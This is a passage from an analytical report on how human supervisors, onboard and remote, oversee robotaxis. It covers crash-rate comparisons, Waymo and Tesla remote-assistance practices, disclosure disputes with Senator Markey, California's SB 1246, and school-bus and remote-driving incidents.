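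Federal law has left American companies considerable freedom. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments of their test programmes. NHTSA (2020) replied, but the assessments remained voluntary.

### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

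Comparing crash rates with and without supervisors in the same city is one way to judge the effect of removing them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) does this for San Francisco, excluding freeways. Its figures for Uber's mileage and crashes in 2020 come from the state utilities regulator. Its data on supervised cars come from reports that Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox filed with California's DMV between late 2019 and late 2022. For driverless cars, it combines the utilities regulator's figures with NHTSA's crash file, up to August 2023.

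| Driving in San Francisco | Million miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Supervised automated cars | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymo, unpaid rides | 0.99 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise, unpaid rides | 0.46 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Driverless Cruise, paid rides | 0.27 | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's 14 crashes are consistent with a true crash rate of about 8 to 24 per million miles, so they don't show whether its driverless cars did better or worse than Uber drivers or supervised cars. Cruise's rate was about four times the supervised rate, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Chen and Shladover still considered the samples too small to conclude whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

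This table cannot show whether removing the supervisor made Cruise's cars four times as dangerous or left Waymo's unchanged, because the supervised and driverless cars also differed in other ways. The supervised figure combines four companies, whose systems ranged from early to mature, and includes months when the pandemic had emptied the streets. The driverless cars came later, with newer software, and drove more at night, when fewer people were on the streets. A company also chooses when to remove its supervisors, and will normally do so where it expects its cars to do best.

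The supervised rate also leaves out crashes that supervisors prevented. In Waymo's Phoenix data, operators prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that their cars would otherwise have had. If supervisors in San Francisco prevented the same share, the 15.7 crashes per million miles would have been about 38 without them. That calculation uses one company's figure from a different city, but it shows that the similar crash rates of Uber drivers and supervised cars are weak evidence of how safely the software drives alone.

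### How good a safeguard is the supervisor?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was active and an operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes, according to NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. It kept reclassifying her, never predicted that she would cross, and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

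At roughly 40 mph, the car was about 100 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian and about 21 metres away when it identified the danger. Stopping from that speed takes about 23 metres of hard braking, so it was too late to stop. A driver who needed a second and a half to react could have stopped within about 50 metres. The street was lit, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

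Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a phone. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it.

Researchers had known for decades that people get worse at watching for rare events over time, so the problem went beyond one careless employee. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. After the first half-hour they missed noticeably more of the jumps. Supervising a good automated car is similar because the supervisor rarely needs to respond.

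Watching the road may not be enough either. Trent Victor, who later worked on Waymo's 2020 study, and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit it even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

Waymo's data are the best evidence on the other side. If the simulations are right, its operators prevented 14 of the 15 contacts with crossing or turning vehicles. But Waymo selects operators with good driving records, trains them, restricts their use of phones and monitors them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers do, so companies that take less care with their operators are unlikely to get the same results.

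Takeovers can also come too late. In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes that Chen and Shladover studied, the safety driver had switched off the automation just before impact. The reports don't show whether the takeover made each crash milder or worse.

Supervision also becomes harder as the software improves. Waymo's operators prevented a contact about once every 226,000 miles, which at an average of 20 mph is more than five years of full-time work for one person. Operators took over far more often for minor reasons, which may have helped to keep them alert, but those takeovers should also become rarer. A supervisor is therefore most valuable while the software still makes frequent mistakes, because better software leaves fewer crashes to prevent and probably makes the supervisor less ready to prevent them.

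### What evidence would settle it?

The cleanest test would be to run the same software on the same streets at the same hours and choose at random which cars carried a supervisor. Any lasting difference in crashes would then be due to the supervisor. The software could not be updated during the test because, as Jang points out, each release changes the risk.

Such a test would take a lot of driving. Suppose supervised cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same rate as Waymo's driverless cars, and removing the supervisor doubled that rate. The supervised and unsupervised groups would each need to drive about 34 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Waymo's fleet could drive that far without supervisors in about two months, but the supervised cars would need around 850 supervisors working full time for a year.

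Counting every reportable crash would cut the distance to about four million miles per group. But in many of these crashes, another driver hits a stationary robotaxi, which a supervisor can hardly prevent, and including them would obscure an increase in other crashes. Crashes between crossing or turning vehicles would be more informative, because supervisors prevented most of those in Phoenix. Waymo's driverless cars now have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark. This is good evidence that removing its supervisors did not bring many such crashes back, though it doesn't show whether supervisors could have prevented some of the 15 that still happened.

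A company could run an easier test by publishing its predicted driverless crash rate before it removes the supervisors, and then the actual rate for the same software over the first few million miles. If crashes were much more frequent than predicted, the company would have removed its supervisors too soon. Waymo makes this comparison internally, according to Favarò and colleagues. Tesla could also have learned a good deal in early 2026, when cars with and without monitors were driving in Austin at the same time. Outsiders could learn from that period only if Tesla published the miles, crashes and software version for each group, and identified the rides on which another car followed the robotaxi.

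## What do remote workers do, and how often are they needed?

An onboard supervisor watches the road and decides when to step in, whereas Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars and are called on when the software is uncertain how to proceed. If the software misinterprets a scene without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and the remote centre may learn of the mistake only after the car has stopped or hit something. Remote workers therefore handle a narrower set of problems than onboard supervisors do. None of the main American operators publishes how often its cars request help.

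### One request, step by step

Suppose a removal van is blocking a narrow street and its crew have put out two cones. The van might leave in a minute or stay all afternoon, and the car's software can't tell which. Waymo explained what happens next in its letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, one of the replies in the collection that opens with Interiano:

1. The ADS sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed, because Waymo regards the extra information as a useful safeguard.
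2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free worker who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The ADS keeps control of the car and goes on working at the problem. Most of the time, it finds an answer before the worker gives one.
4. If it doesn't, the worker replies. Waymo puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds".
5. The ADS checks the advice against what its sensors show at that moment. It then follows the advice, delays it or rejects it.
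6. The worker returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

A Waymo spokesperson said the requests are generally multiple-choice questions, according to Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026). For the van, the options might be to wait or go round. In harder cases, the worker suggests a path. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean or still occupied.

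The fifth step is needed because the street can change while the worker is thinking. In a demonstration video mentioned in Waymo's letter, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, and the worker suggested that it rejoin traffic. This check has failed at least once, when a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

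Remote workers mainly keep the service running. Waymo says it didn't design remote assistance to prevent imminent collisions. At 25 mph a car travels about 56 metres in five seconds, so remote workers who take several seconds to reply can't prevent collisions with crossing or turning vehicles the way Waymo's onboard operators did in Phoenix.

A smaller group at Waymo, the Event Response Team, handles the aftermath of crashes. Its members talk to passengers and police, collect data for reports to regulators, and arrange towing. They all work in the United States, whereas about half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines.

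### From advice to remote driving

In his letters to the companies, Markey (2026) argued that the difference between driving a car remotely and giving its software specific directions can be hard to see in practice. One test is whether the worker or the automated driving system (ADS) is monitoring for obstacles while the car moves. If a worker suggests a path round a van and the ADS steers along it, ready to brake for a pedestrian, the ADS is still the driver.

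Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving, though the company doesn't count it as such. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company had never used the tool outside training.

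Tesla allows its remote workers to do considerably more. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems and lock its doors. If everything else fails, they can drive it. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though Tesla's letter says elsewhere that the car must be stationary. The software then limits them to 10 mph. The system checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car before it accepts any commands.

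| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Answers requests from the ADS | Answers requests from the ADS or from passengers | Monitors the fleet; gives guidance when the ADS requests it |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | Several centres in the United States |
| One-way delay | Median of 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed | 333 milliseconds at worst |
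| Power to move the car | Suggests paths; can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Suggests or changes paths; short nudges; remote driving up to 10 mph | Suggests paths only |

Tesla allows remote driving because a remote worker may be able to move a car that has stopped in traffic long before an employee or a firefighter arrives. This is a sensible reason, but the worker sees the street only through cameras and a network connection. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, engineering professor Missy Cummings objects to the industry's secrecy about remote operations. She argues that companies keep quiet because the details would show how limited the cars' abilities are.

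The independent audit that Waymo cites gives some support to its account of its remote workers. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote centres and, according to Waymo, found that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance as distinct from remote driving. The audit covered training and procedures, and Waymo has not published any figures from it on how often its cars request help.

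### Does the delay matter?

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote centre. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports figures that vary between companies. May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets in several American cities, gave a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Nuro gave a figure of 200 milliseconds. Motional, another robotaxi developer, said information took 300 milliseconds to reach the worker and 80 to return to the car.

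Markey's office warns that a delay of about 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 study. With that delay, a Tesla moving at 10 mph would travel 1.3 metres before a remote worker saw a pedestrian already visible from the car. The worker's command to brake then has to travel back to the car, which could double the distance. At Waymo's lower speed of 2 mph, the car would move only 27 centimetres before the worker saw the pedestrian.

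Network delay matters much less for remote assistance. Waymo's overseas workers receive images a tenth of a second later than its American ones, but both groups take seconds to read the scene and reply. The street can change more during those seconds than during the extra tenth. The main protection is the car's own check before it moves, which must work regardless of network speed. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

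Latency matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets remote workers drive, but Tesla didn't provide a latency figure.

Markey also objects that distance makes overseas assistance riskier. Waymo replies that delay depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance, and points out that its two American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The route may explain most of the delay, but the Philippine centres still have a longer delay than the American ones.

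He also objects that Waymo's workers in the Philippines hold local driving licences, not American ones. Waymo does train them on the rules of the roads where its cars drive. A worker who has to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus needs to know the American rule, and training can teach that as well as a licence test can. Waymo publishes no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how well its training teaches these rules.

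A failed connection matters more than a slow one. Waymo and Zoox say their cars can pull over by themselves if the connection fails. Markey's office replies that this assumes the car can reach a safe stop without advice, which may not be true if the situation that prompted the request also prevents the car from pulling over.

### How many cars does each worker look after?

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per worker. Many of those cars were parked or charging. The fleet drove four million miles a week, an average of about 23,800 miles every hour. If cars on the road averaged 15 mph, including stops, about 1,600 were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per worker.

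Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 workers as "overseeing" the 3,000 robotaxis, which suggests constant monitoring, but Waymo says nobody monitors the cars constantly.

A December 2023 guide from China's transport ministry calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully automated taxis running without an onboard supervisor. It allows these taxis in designated areas if the city government agrees. The guide is a trial document, not a law, and it is unclear whether the ministry has changed the ratio since.

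Baidu appears to have started close to that ratio. Press accounts from 2024 described one remote worker for about three Apollo Go cars in Wuhan. Baidu has shown remote cockpits with a steering wheel and pedals, so its staff can drive a car remotely as well as advise it.

Pony.ai claims far more cars per worker. In 2025 its management told investors that one remote assistant looked after about 20 cars and that the company aimed to raise this to 30 by the end of the year. Pony.ai may be counting a different job from the ministry's "remote safety officer", or cities may allow more cars per worker than the guide recommends. The claim needs some caution because companies like to quote investors a high number, which means lower labour costs per ride. WeRide's current ratio is unclear.

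Californian legislators also tried to set a ratio. An early version of Senate Bill 1246, on driverless vehicles, required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. By June 2026 the bill required one for every five, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Applied to Waymo's whole fleet in February, the later ratio would have required about 320 people on duty for the cars on the road, or 600 if parked cars counted too.

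The committee cited a study by Bogg and Birrell of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. People did best with five and could briefly cope with up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for faults and take over unnecessarily. This suggests that a ratio of one person to three vehicles could make supervision worse.

But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch cars, whereas Waymo's workers answer questions. Watching five screens takes up a person's whole attention even when nothing happens. Someone who answers questions can serve five cars or 500, depending on how often the questions come and how long each takes.

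| Company or rule | Cars per remote worker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43, or about 23 counting only cars on the road | Waymo's fleet and staff; the second figure assumes 15 mph |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | About 20, with a target of 30 | Company's statements to investors |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan, 2024 | About 3 | Press accounts |
| WeRide | Unclear | – |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Company's statement |
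| Chinese transport ministry's guide, 2023 | No more than 3 | Remote safety officers |
| Drafts of California's SB 1246, 2026 | No more than 3, later 5 | Remote assistants and remote drivers |

Answering questions is tiring because the worker has to make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds, many times a shift. This differs from the fatigue of a safety driver, who has to watch for rare events. The companies manage fatigue differently. May Mobility gives its workers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's workers typically spend seven and a half hours of each shift at their screens. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, uses twelve-hour shifts. Waymo lets workers log out whenever they are tired and immediately suspends their certification if they make a mistake. None of the companies has published evidence of how these arrangements affect the quality of the answers.

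### Seven companies, no rate

Senator Ed Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. His questions included how often their cars requested help per mile or per trip, and how often a human response changed what the car was going to do. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines but could not say how many. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, later asked the transport department to investigate Waymo's use of these workers.

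All seven companies withheld the rate. They gave different reasons, or none:

- Waymo called it a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests wasn't material to understanding how well the software performs.
- Tesla also cited trade secrets.
- May Mobility replied that its rate keeps changing and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so publishing it could mislead people.
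- Nuro replied that details of its operations could expose security weaknesses, private data or proprietary information.
- Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that it has procedures to support its lorries.
- Motional and Zoox described their remote operations without giving a rate or a specific reason for leaving it out.

In his office's report of 31 March, Markey replied that the companies were hiding how autonomous their cars were. He found Tesla's refusal especially concerning because its remote workers can drive the cars.

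May Mobility's argument is the best of these. A cautious system that asks for confirmation before passing every double-parked van would request assistance much more often than one that guesses, even if it drove more safely. California's disengagement reports had the same weakness. But this argument justifies agreeing on definitions before publishing the rates, not withholding them permanently.

Waymo is right that a request isn't the same as a need for help. Suppose its cars sent 100 requests, resolved 80 on their own and received answers to the other 20, and that 12 of those answers confirmed the car's plan while eight changed it. There would be more than twelve times as many requests as changed plans. Markey asked for both figures, so Waymo could have put the number of requests in context by giving the number of times a person changed the car's plan.

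Motional came closest to publishing a trend in how often its cars need remote help. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. If the cars needed other kinds of help as often per mile in both years, total interactions per mile fell by nearly 90%. But the obstacle share would also fall if other kinds of interaction became more frequent, so the percentages alone don't show that the cars need less help.

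### Laws and rules since the inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he would soon introduce a bill covering remote workers' location and qualifications, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it yet. In January, before the inquiry, he introduced a bill that would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stoppages, but his office's description of it does not say they would have to report requests for remote help (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

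Federal officials have focused on how the cars behave. In July the Trump administration was working on new safety requirements for driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September the transport department published a national strategy that promises a first step towards performance standards for automated driving systems but imposes no binding duties.

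California went further, though not as far as the drafts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes the final law, and comparing that account with the June draft suggests that legislators dropped or narrowed three provisions:

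| Subject | Draft of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | One remote worker for every five robotaxis | No ratio mentioned; enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions |
| Location and licence | Remote assistants and remote drivers in the United States with a California licence | Remote drivers in the United States with a licence valid in California |
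| Public statistics | Monthly figures that included incidents in which remote workers took control | Quarterly figures drawn from records of incidents and response times |

The second change matters most to Waymo. Its workers in the Philippines give advice and don't drive, so a rule that covers only remote drivers probably won't affect them. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, also describes the location rule as one for remote drivers.

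The industry's trade association argued that legislators should see how California's 30-second rule for emergency calls worked before putting a ratio into law. The Assembly committee questioned the licence requirement, because remote assistants don't perform the dynamic driving task and a California licence would exclude workers from other states. These criticisms are fair, but the draft's monthly statistics would have given the public at least a partial count of human interventions, which no other American rule appears to require.

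### The rate Cruise disclosed

Cruise is the only large operator known to have disclosed how often its cars needed remote help, and it did so under pressure. In November 2023, a month after the crash that ended its driverless service, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every two and a half to five miles. The company then confirmed that its cars started a remote session about every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said cars spent 2% to 4% of their driving time in these sessions.

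Vogt added that the cars resolved many requests before a person looked at them, and that many others were quick confirmations. He thought there was little to gain from lowering the rate much further, because remote help was already cheap and useful. The rate was therefore partly a choice. A company can lower it by letting its cars make more decisions alone, which won't necessarily make them safer.

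These figures are fairly consistent with one another. If the cars averaged 12 mph, they took about 22 minutes to drive 4.5 miles, and 3% of that time is about 40 seconds per session. A remote worker responsible for 15 to 20 cars would have had sessions open 30% to 80% of the time.

### What 70 workers could handle

The number of remote workers Waymo employs may be a poor guide to how often its cars need help. Seventy workers on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars drive four million miles in that time, or about 340 miles for each hour worked.

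The next step requires two numbers that Waymo doesn't publish: how long a request takes and how busy the workers are. If a request took 30 seconds, a worker who was never idle could handle 120 an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. If the workers were busy only 5% of the time, the cars would be getting help once every 57 miles. Other assumptions widen the range:

| Worker's time per request | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy 5% of the time |
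|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One every 0.9 miles | One every 1.9 miles | One every 19 miles |
| 30 seconds | One every 2.8 miles | One every 5.7 miles | One every 57 miles |
| 2 minutes | One every 11 miles | One every 23 miles | One every 227 miles |

Even if Waymo's cars needed a worker as often as Cruise's did in 2023, once every 4.5 miles for 40 seconds, only about 60 of the 70 workers would be busy on average.

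An average response within seconds doesn't show that Waymo's workers are mostly idle, because a large pool can be busy and still respond quickly. If requests arrived at random and any worker could take any of them, about one request in seven would have to wait for a free worker, for about four seconds on average. Real waits would be longer, because the workers have different certifications and demand rises and falls during the day.

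Companies also staff for busy periods, so average staffing is a poor measure of average need. Zoox tracks how busy its workers are and, if they have too much to do, will bring in more workers or reduce the number of cars available. Some of Waymo's 70 workers are on the Event Response Team and may spend an hour on one crash. Requests that the ADS resolves alone may take none of the workers' time, so the cars could send far more requests than the table suggests.

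The only account from inside Waymo comes from an anonymous former remote operator, who told Reuters in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Markey contrasted this with the 21 disengagements that Waymo reported for more than 600,000 test miles in 2020, and found the difference unexplained. The most likely explanation is that the two numbers measure different things, since answering a car's request for help doesn't normally count as a disengagement. If today's workers also handled 30 requests in an eight-hour shift, Waymo's cars would get help about once every 90 miles. This is only an illustration, because the software and the number of cars per worker have changed since 2021.

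Waymo's rate is probably well below Cruise's. Waymo says software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, and it has had several more years than Cruise to make them. But it has not disclosed the original rate, the current rate or the size of the reduction, although it tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan shifts.

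## Where has remote supervision failed?

Whether remote help is correct and arrives in time matters more than how often a robotaxi needs it. No operator publishes an error rate for its remote workers. The known failures became public because a school bus camera recorded them, a company had to report a crash, or stopped cars blocked a street. These cases show ways remote supervision can fail, but they can't be used to estimate its failure rate.

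### The car drives on without asking

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought earlier cases were very likely, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

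Most of the later evidence comes from Austin, where cameras on the school district's buses record vehicles that pass illegally. The district documented 19 such cases involving Waymos that autumn. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

That December, Waymo explained the fault in its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August it released software that changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After the update, a car stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and would then drive on to get out of the way.

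Waymo's account mentions no request for remote help. The software had reached a definite answer, so there was probably no uncertainty to trigger a request, and without one, remote workers wouldn't have known there was a mistake to correct.

An onboard supervisor would probably have prevented most of these violations. The car had already stopped or nearly stopped, the flashing lights and stop arm are easy to see, and a safety driver would only have needed to keep a foot on the brake. Even a monitor in the passenger seat could have ordered the car to stay where it was.

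Two other faults from spring 2026 look similar, though HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports them second-hand. In San Antonio, an empty Waymo's software detected that the water on a flooded section of road might be too deep, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymos also drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, first in Phoenix and then in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is unclear whether any of these cars requested help. Waymo removed flood-prone roads from its service areas and restricted freeway driving, but the Bay Area cases happened after the restrictions began.

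### Did the school-bus recall work?

Waymo dates the first known case of the school-bus fault to 22 September 2025. It installed a software fix in all its cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after that first case, and kept the cars on the road in the meantime. Shepardson reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and that Waymo refused.

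Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo had other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. He also argues that if the fault was new, Waymo's earlier miles had not predicted how safely its cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing indicates that the fault was new. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty software release, so none of those miles could have exposed the problem.

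The violations continued after the update. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more in Austin. By the end of that month, the district's total was 23, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that a Waymo passed another stopped bus in Austin on 25 March.

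On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to formally review whether the company's fix was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, but Waymo had linked 12 citations to the original fault, all from before that date. If NHTSA's total includes those 12, at least 13 incidents must have come later.

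Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if the later incidents all happened between November and March. Austin alone had at least five then, or about one every three school weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have had about seven more incidents in the 20 or so school weeks between April and early November, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 1,000. So if Waymo's claim is accurate, something it did in the spring probably worked. But the claim is hard to check, because a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and in cities without cameras on the buses somebody has to witness it.

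Waymo and Koopman also disagree about how the cars compare with human drivers. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News he was confident that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. He pointed out that drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Koopman roughly estimates that the robotaxis did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

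A rough calculation supports Koopman, at least for autumn 2025. Waymo's 19 violations between mid-August and the end of November would come to about 46 over a full school year, or one for every 220 by human drivers. Waymo had about 250 cars in Austin by June 2026, and probably fewer the previous autumn. Each robotaxi drives about six times as far in a year as a private car, so the fleet was equivalent to at most 1,500 private cars. Its violation rate would have matched that of human drivers only if Austin had no more than about 330,000 cars. The city almost certainly has more, since about a million people live there. Waymo's cars were therefore probably worse than human drivers at this task, though perhaps not ten times worse.

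### The remote worker gives the wrong answer

One of the violations after the recall had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which relies on video evidence.

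Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. Meanwhile, the Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the worker replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt.

A human made the mistake, after the software had correctly stopped the car and sent a sensible question. The November update could not have prevented this, because that recall addressed cars that drove on when they should have stayed stopped. The update may have made such mistakes more likely, if cars that used to drive on now wait and send a request. Waymo has not published enough about either kind of request to show whether this happened.

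This answer came from a worker in Novi, Michigan, not from the overseas staff whom members of Congress had criticised. One mistake doesn't show that American workers err as often as Filipino ones.

It is also unclear why the worker said "No". The view may have been poor, or the lights may have been between flashes in the image. The worker might also have seen other traffic moving past and assumed that the bus was about to leave. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, who also failed to stop despite having a direct view of it.

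Waymo's use of the answer is easier to criticise. The mistaken "no" sent the car past children who were boarding a bus, whereas a mistaken "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps another half a minute. Because the first mistake is so much worse, a single answer should not be enough to permit it. Waymo could require two workers to agree before a car moves. If each worker independently gave a wrong "no" once in 100 cases, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both would see the same images. Under a simpler rule, the car would wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded, whatever the worker answers.

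The ADS is supposed to check the advice against what its sensors detect before it moves. Here it followed the advice even though the stop arms were still out, so that check failed too.

A safety driver in the car would probably have done better than the remote worker. The driver would have seen the whole scene for as long as the car stood there, including the children, and could have looked again before moving. The five human drivers who passed the bus make this somewhat less certain, but a trained supervisor in the first car to stop would have had the time and the duty to judge the situation correctly.

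The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. It estimated in January that its investigation would take 12 to 14 months, so its findings are unlikely before early 2027. It has since added the 25 March case to the investigation. Talk1370 reports that the agency is also reviewing Waymo vehicles that drove past lowered railway-crossing arms in Austin and one that drove the wrong way on a university campus. Waymo is not known to have explained what it changed in its remote procedure after January.

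### The remote driver crashes the car

By October 2026 Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote worker was driving the car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describe them between them:

| Date and place | What the remote driver was doing | What the car hit | Speed | Monitor on board? |
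|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that would not go forward | A kerb and a metal fence | 8 mph | Yes |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph | Yes |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting a car out of a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph | None reported |
| August 2026, Dallas | Passing between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph | None reported |
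| August 2026, Austin | Driving down an alley between a utility pole and a large bin | The bin | 1 mph | None reported |

Electrek reported that the fence crash caused a minor injury. No passengers were on board, so the injured person was presumably the monitor. The other four crashes caused damage but no injuries.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. But the data consist entirely of crash reports, so they would not include a takeover that went well. Tesla doesn't disclose its total number of remote takeovers, so the share that end in a collision is unknown.

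The crash reports suggest that remote driving is riskier per mile than automated driving. By late November, Motorhead had counted 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, including five crashes that happened while a remote worker was driving. The robotaxis had driven about 2.8 million miles by then, counting only the published figures for cars with and without monitors. If remote workers drove 1% of that distance, their five crashes would come to one every 5,600 miles, while the other 38 would come to one every 73,000 miles. The 1% figure is generous, because the software limits remote driving to 10 mph and Tesla uses it as a last resort.

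The comparison is partly unfair to remote drivers, because they take over only when the software has failed to find a way out, often in a tight space, and people also scrape their own cars in narrow alleys. Still, the comparison shows that a remote driver is a poor substitute for software that can handle these situations itself. A remote driver has to judge the gap beside a parked SUV from camera images that arrive late, while a person in the car can lean out to check it.

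Two of the crashes suggest that an onboard supervisor will not always help. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the monitors were behind the wheel in both the July and January crashes. If so, each could have braked, and could have driven the car out without calling anyone. They may have been watching less closely because somebody else was in charge, or had only a second or so to react. At 9 mph a car covers four metres in a second. When two people can control a car, the company has to make clear which of them is responsible for stopping it.

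In the other three crashes, no employee was on board as far as the reports show. A safety driver would probably have avoided the SUV and the bin, but may not have avoided the tree stump, because grass hid it.

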